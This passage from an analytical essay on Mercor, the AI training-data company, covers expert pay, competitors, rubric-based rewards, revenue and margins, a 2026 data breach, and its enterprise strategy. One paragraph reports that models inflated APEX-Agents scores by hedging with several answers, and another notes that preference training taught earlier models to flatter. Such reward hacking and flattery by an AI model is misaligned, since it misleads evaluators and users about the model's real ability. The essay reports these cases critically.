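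The $30 figure is plausible, since Dzieza and Field report that Surge AI, one of the older firms, paid around that much, which was more than Scale paid. Foody's figure for the top of Mercor's range varies. He said $500 an hour, but a month later Zeff (2025), in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, reported a maximum of $200. Mercor advertised $150 an hour for poets, and Moneywise found a listing for writing experts at $75 to $150.

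The $95 figure is consistent with Mercor's total payments. Foody said its experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter of 2026, or about 27,000 hours a day. Mercor reportedly paid them roughly $2 million to $4 million a day, which works out to about $73 to $146 an hour on average. This is only a rough check because the dates of the figures don't match exactly.

A lot of low-paid work, such as the video tagging for Meta, can still fall below the median. Foody didn't say whether he calculated his median across workers, hours or job listings. If he used listings, a project with thousands of workers might barely affect it.

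### Rivals with the same idea

Other companies, including Turing, micro1 and Handshake, moved in the same direction. OpenAI approached Turing in 2022. Micro1 began that year by placing software engineers it had vetted with AI, which was almost exactly Mercor's first business, and later moved into data. Its annualized revenue grew from $10 million to $100 million during 2025, according to a Reuters report that Dzieza and Field cite. Handshake opened its data business in early 2025 and passed a $150 million run rate that November.

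This is good evidence that demand shifted, since these companies had different founders and customers. It also makes it hard to believe that only Mercor saw the change coming. Foody said on Lenny's Podcast that a bunch of companies had "chased after" the market once Mercor's revenue took off in early 2024. That could be true of Handshake, and perhaps of micro1, but Turing was in the market before Mercor. Zeff seems about right that Mercor was one of the first to pay skilled American professionals large sums for this work, and that most of its competitors have since caught on.

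Edwin Chen, who founded Surge, had complained about quality even earlier. In his previous jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook, he had received badly labeled data from suppliers he called "body shops", which tried to make up for unqualified workers by hiring more of them. He still thinks most of his competitors are like this. Foody calls Surge and Scale legacy crowdsourcers. Both men have a commercial interest in the argument, and the labs hold the evidence that could settle it, namely how much each supplier's data improves a model.

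Labs still use crowd workers too. Chen says they keep buying the older kinds of data alongside the new ones, and Mercor's video-tagging project for Meta looks much more like crowd work than like expert work such as a banker writing a rubric.

### Can one score capture good work?

Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, has a more basic doubt about reinforcement learning. She told Dzieza and Field that it "wants one reward function" and is not very good at finding solutions when several conflicting values matter. She thinks a very different method may be necessary.

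A rubric can list any number of values, but it has to combine them into a single score, so someone has to decide in advance how much each is worth. In the hospital contract, Edit B beat Edit A by 70% to 60% because the lawyer gave the data breach four times the weight of the payment dates. If all four criteria counted equally, as they do in APEX, A would win by 75% to 50%, and training would push the model toward edits like A instead.

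Foody doesn't seem to have replied to Pineau directly, but he has answered similar objections. He wrote in June 2025 that experts often support several valid opinions, and that rubrics are a way to learn from that "messiness". Cowen told him that, for the philosopher Immanuel Kant, taste is exactly what a rubric can't capture. Foody suggested using preference ratings, with people of good taste choosing between pairs of answers until the model learns what they like. That avoids writing down the criteria, but the training still turns the choices into a single reward. Such ratings also taught earlier models to flatter.

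In July 2026, Mercor's researchers discovered that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. The rubrics checked whether the right answer was there but didn't penalize extra guesses. Bennett and colleagues introduced a grader that gives such hedging a zero. Some older models' scores then fell by more than 20%, even when the models were warned not to hedge. Newer models' scores mostly didn't fall.

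Mercor could fix this because it had made sure that every revised task had one correct answer. The rising scores are therefore good evidence that rubrics can measure this kind of work, but much weaker evidence that rubrics can judge a poem, or a contract on which two good lawyers would disagree. Foody accepts that someone has to choose whose judgment counts. When asked about poetry, he said there was "really no correct answer" on whether to follow a consensus or a few top experts, and that different labs would choose differently.

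## Is Mercor still a hiring marketplace?

People often ask Foody whether Mercor is a labor marketplace or a data company. On Lenny's Podcast in September 2025, he answered that labs mainly need a labor marketplace, which implies that Mercor kept its founding idea and changed only who was hiring. He compared the company to Uber or DoorDash, but with workers who are more skilled and better treated. He also contrasted it with expert networks such as AlphaSights, which usually arrange a single call with an expert, while Mercor hires people for whole projects.

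Nine months later, in June 2026, he used Uber to make a different point on the podcast 20VC. He said that a talent network powers Mercor much as drivers power Uber, but "that's not the end product", according to Podcast Digest's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility*. Customers buy finished tasks, and a lab might pay $1,000 for one that improves its model. Mercor finds the experts, runs the platform they work on, manages the project and checks the results.

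### What Mercor sells now

The newer answer is closer to what Mercor offers. When Foody announced the latest funding round in November 2026, Mercor's website menu listed human data, ready-made datasets, robotics, "data monetization" and enterprise AI. *Mercor*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, explains that the enterprise product records how a company's staff work, turns this into specifications for AI agents and uses the agents' failures to improve them. Experts could still browse job listings on the site, but the menu had nothing for an employer who just wanted to hire someone.

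Nobody seems to have reported that Mercor shut down ordinary job placement. Sacra still lists a typical fee of 30% for direct placements, but it also describes an AI-powered recruiting marketplace as something Mercor hopes to build. Either way, placement must now be a small part of the business. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models. The other 9%, about $55 million, must include revenue from application startups, large enterprises and any ordinary placements.

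Mercor still runs a labor marketplace, but mainly to staff its own projects. It still uses much of its original hiring software. Startups used to pick their own engineers, but labs that pay by the task leave most of the choosing to Mercor.

### From $1 million to $2 billion

Mercor has reportedly grown very fast. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of this growth came from customers who left Scale after Meta bought a stake in the company in June 2025.

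| Date | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $100 million | SiliconANGLE |
| September 2025 | $500 million | Quinn |
| March 2026 | $1 billion | Quinn |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | Quinn |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion (estimate) | Sacra |

Mercor advertises that it grew from $1 million to $500 million in 17 months, a period that starts in about April 2024, just before it began working directly with labs. It took 32 months to reach $500 million from its founding in January 2023. Foody later told Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, that Mercor had gone from $1 million to $2 billion in 24 months, which moves the starting point to June 2024. Both versions measure the growth of the data business, because they leave out the first year or more, when Mercor was placing engineers.

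Sacra estimates $34.6 million for the end of 2024, below the $50 million that Foody says he promised Benchmark and roughly delivered. But Mercor was growing by more than 50% a month at the time, so less than a month's growth would close the gap.

A fast-growing company's run rate is also much higher than the money it has taken in. The Information reports that the $614 million was 70% more than Mercor's revenue for all of 2025, so that year's revenue must have been about $360 million. Sacra puts the run rate at the end of that year at $760 million. The run rates are still consistent with the revenue in the documents. A run rate of $760 million is about $63 million a month, $1 billion is $83.3 million a month according to Gazetteer SF, and $2 billion is $167 million a month. If revenue climbed steadily between those points, the total for the first half of 2026 would be a little over $600 million,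 very close to the documents' figure.

### How much of the revenue Mercor keeps

All these figures count everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to experts. Sacra puts the experts' share at 60% to 70%. At a $2 billion run rate, experts would get $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion a year, and Mercor would keep $600 million to $800 million for its other costs and profit.

Critics say the larger number is gross merchandise value, the total that changes hands on a marketplace. Foody replied on 20VC that Mercor has a gross margin of 30% to 40% and that the experts are "only one part of the broader value chain". That margin is roughly the share the critics say Mercor keeps, so he and the critics disagree about what to call the rest of the money.

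A similar question determines how much revenue a company reports under accounting rules. A company that controls a service before the customer gets it generally counts the full price as revenue, while one that only arranges for somebody else to provide it counts just its fee. Foody's newer description of Mercor, as a seller of finished tasks that it manages and checks, supports counting the full price, while his older description of it as a marketplace supports counting the fee. According to SiliconANGLE, Mercor said on its website in September 2025 that it charged a flat percentage, which also supports counting the fee. Uber, Foody's favorite comparison, generally leaves drivers' earnings out of its revenue from American rides.

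TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reported that Mercor also defended the practice that month by saying that audit firms recommend it and that Surge and Scale follow it too. That makes Mercor's revenue fair to compare with theirs, but less fair to compare with that of a software company, which often keeps 70% or more of what customers pay.

Mercor expects to keep a larger share of its revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, puts Mercor's gross margin at about 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030, and attributes the increase to larger scale and a different mix of business. At 56%, experts would get less than half of what customers pay, down from about two-thirds now. They could still earn the same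 hourly rates if Mercor sold more software or sold the same dataset to several customers.

### Dependence on a few labs

Mercor's documents aren't enough to check Foody's comparison with Nvidia directly, because the 91% covers a category of customer rather than a handful of companies. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Mercor has named the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab to potential investors.

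A bigger weakness of the comparison is that Nvidia's customers have few good alternatives to its chips, while AI developers already use several data suppliers each. As Dzieza and Field point out, developers left Scale quickly when they stopped trusting it. Foody makes the same kind of argument about AI models, telling 20VC that access to them will become a commodity because "the switching costs are zero". Switching data suppliers isn't free, since a new one has to recruit and train people for the project, but a lab that already has two suppliers can send the next order to the other one.

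When Foody appeared on Lenny's Podcast, the host said Mercor had never lost a customer. That record faced its first serious test in March 2026, when attackers got into Mercor's systems through malicious code they had put into LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use to build AI tools. Lazarus reports that they took an estimated four terabytes of data, including contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans and interview recordings. They also got internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement learning systems. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale.

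For the labs, this was a risk of sharing a supplier with their competitors. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) first reported, and other labs began reconsidering their work with it. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the hackers had obtained its proprietary datasets, according to Benzinga. Anthropic also investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

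Mercor says the breach ended up strengthening its relationships. Foody told Quinn that the company was confident it would come through because it understood exactly what had happened and knew its customers well. Quinn writes that in the 60 days after the breach, Mercor expanded its work with all the frontier labs and added $300 million to its run rate, equivalent to an extra $25 million a month.

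"All" needs an exception for Meta. Recall's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026), a summary of the 20VC episode, reports that Foody said in June that the relationship with Meta was paused, though not only because of security. He said OpenAI and the other labs were doing more with Mercor than before. But in July he told Lazarus that "every frontier lab" had expanded its relationship with Mercor since the breach, and that all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Tesla were customers, which would include Meta. Two weeks later, 茄子 reported that Meta had not resumed work. Perhaps Foody doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or counts a paused customer as a customer.

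He seems to be right about the overall effect. Mercor could hardly have reached $614 million by the end of June if the other big labs had left too. Lazarus suggests that the customers are loyal or that they have nowhere else to go for so much work. It may also be that the labs' demand was growing so fast that Mercor could lose a customer as large as Meta and still double its run rate. If so, we can't infer much from the breach about what would happen if a big customer left in a year when demand was flat.

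Another threat, Scale's trade-secrets case against Mercor, is probably over. Sacra lists it as voluntarily dismissed with prejudice, which would mean Scale can't bring the same claims again.

### The turn to enterprises

Mercor plans to depend less on the labs that make foundation models by also selling to AI startups and large companies. According to 茄子, it forecasts that these customers will bring in more revenue than the labs by 2028, and that the labs' share will fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising materials already name Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the finance software company Ramp as customers.

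Foody argued for this in his November post, writing that "every job in the economy will need its own agents". A company can start from a capable open model and post-train it for far less than a frontier lab would spend. But the model has to learn both how people generally do a task and how the company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. Mercor would build an eval from the company's real work, use it to find where the model fails, and supply the training to fix those failures.

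Some of the training takes place in software from Deeptune, a New York startup that Mercor bought in July 2026. Deeptune builds copies of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack in which agents can practice. Mercor was already a customer, and Foody had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round a few months before. He told Lazarus that a future acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, points out that Foody had a conflict of interest, because he would gain from a high price as an owner of Deeptune but should have wanted a low one as head of Mercor. Neither company disclosed the price, so outsiders can't tell whether the conflict affected it. Mercor also hired a chief scientist, Jason Wei, who is known for early work on getting language models to reason step by step.

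Mercor raised the $750 million round in November at a $20 billion valuation, from investors including Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom. Some of the money went to employees who sold shares, and Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, notes that Mercor hasn't said how much. The valuation is about seven times Mercor's gross run rate, using Sacra's $3 billion estimate, and about 20 times what Mercor keeps, if it still keeps a third.

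Foody argues that serving both labs and enterprises is an advantage, since "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other", but that might alarm an enterprise. According to Sacra, banks, consultancies and law firms won't give their internal workflows to labs that could automate their business, and Mercor offers the labs a way around this by hiring the firms' former employees. Mercor now wants those same firms as customers. Foody doesn't say in his post what would keep one client's methods from benefiting another, and the March breach has probably made that question harder to answer. He told Lenny's Podcast that some companies have a different fear and don't want an eval because it would provide evidence that AI can automate what they do.

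Hiremath leads the enterprise business and now seems to share the top job with Foody. Foody signed the November post "Co-founder / CEO", but "CEO" may just be shorthand. Riley, writing the same day, calls both men co-chief executives, as do Quinn and Contrary Research. Contrary Research lists Hiremath as the former chief technology officer, and 茄子 still gave him that title in July, so he probably changed roles between July and November, unless the July article was out of date.

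### How long will labs need experts?

Foody told Quinn there would be "enormous demand for human labor and human jobs for many decades to come". He reasons that much professional knowledge exists only in people's heads, and models will have to learn it piece by piece. On Lenny's Podcast he said the work would last as long as humans can do anything in the economy that models can't.

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thinks labs are spending more than ever on data for narrower and narrower uses, and he predicts that good human data in each field will be the main bottleneck. Foody agrees with him about where things are heading. Kang also described the other possibility to Dzieza and Field. If the labs are right about general AI, a model that has learned math and accounting should be able to do taxes without a new batch of tax data. The need for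 human data would then fall as models improved, until the labs could do without people entirely. Both Kang and Foody think this would be bad for companies like Mercor.

Foody's explanation is that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", meaning that a model gets better at what it trains on and at closely related tasks, but not at everything. Labs therefore need evals for each thing they want the model to do. Events in the year since mostly support him. Models improved enormously on Mercor's own tests, and labs bought more data. But rising sales don't show how large the radius is, because competing labs might spend heavily on expert data right up to the point where they stop needing it.

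Some of Foody's evidence is also out of date. In September 2025 he supported his view by saying that models couldn't schedule a meeting, draft his emails or use basic tools. A year later, the best agents could use office software well enough to complete most of the tasks on APEX-Agents. GLM 4.7's gain on OpenAI's test after training on Mercor's tasks also complicates his case. The gain is a good reason to buy Mercor's data, but the more that training on some tasks helps with others, the less data a lab needs for the next profession.

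Selling to enterprises protects Mercor if a lab switches to another supplier or cuts its budget. It protects Mercor much less if Foody is wrong about generalization, because a model that could learn any job from a company's documents and a few corrections wouldn't need a custom eval and months of post-training. Mercor's customers would still want some way to check the model's work, and they might pay experts for that, but probably far fewer than they do now.
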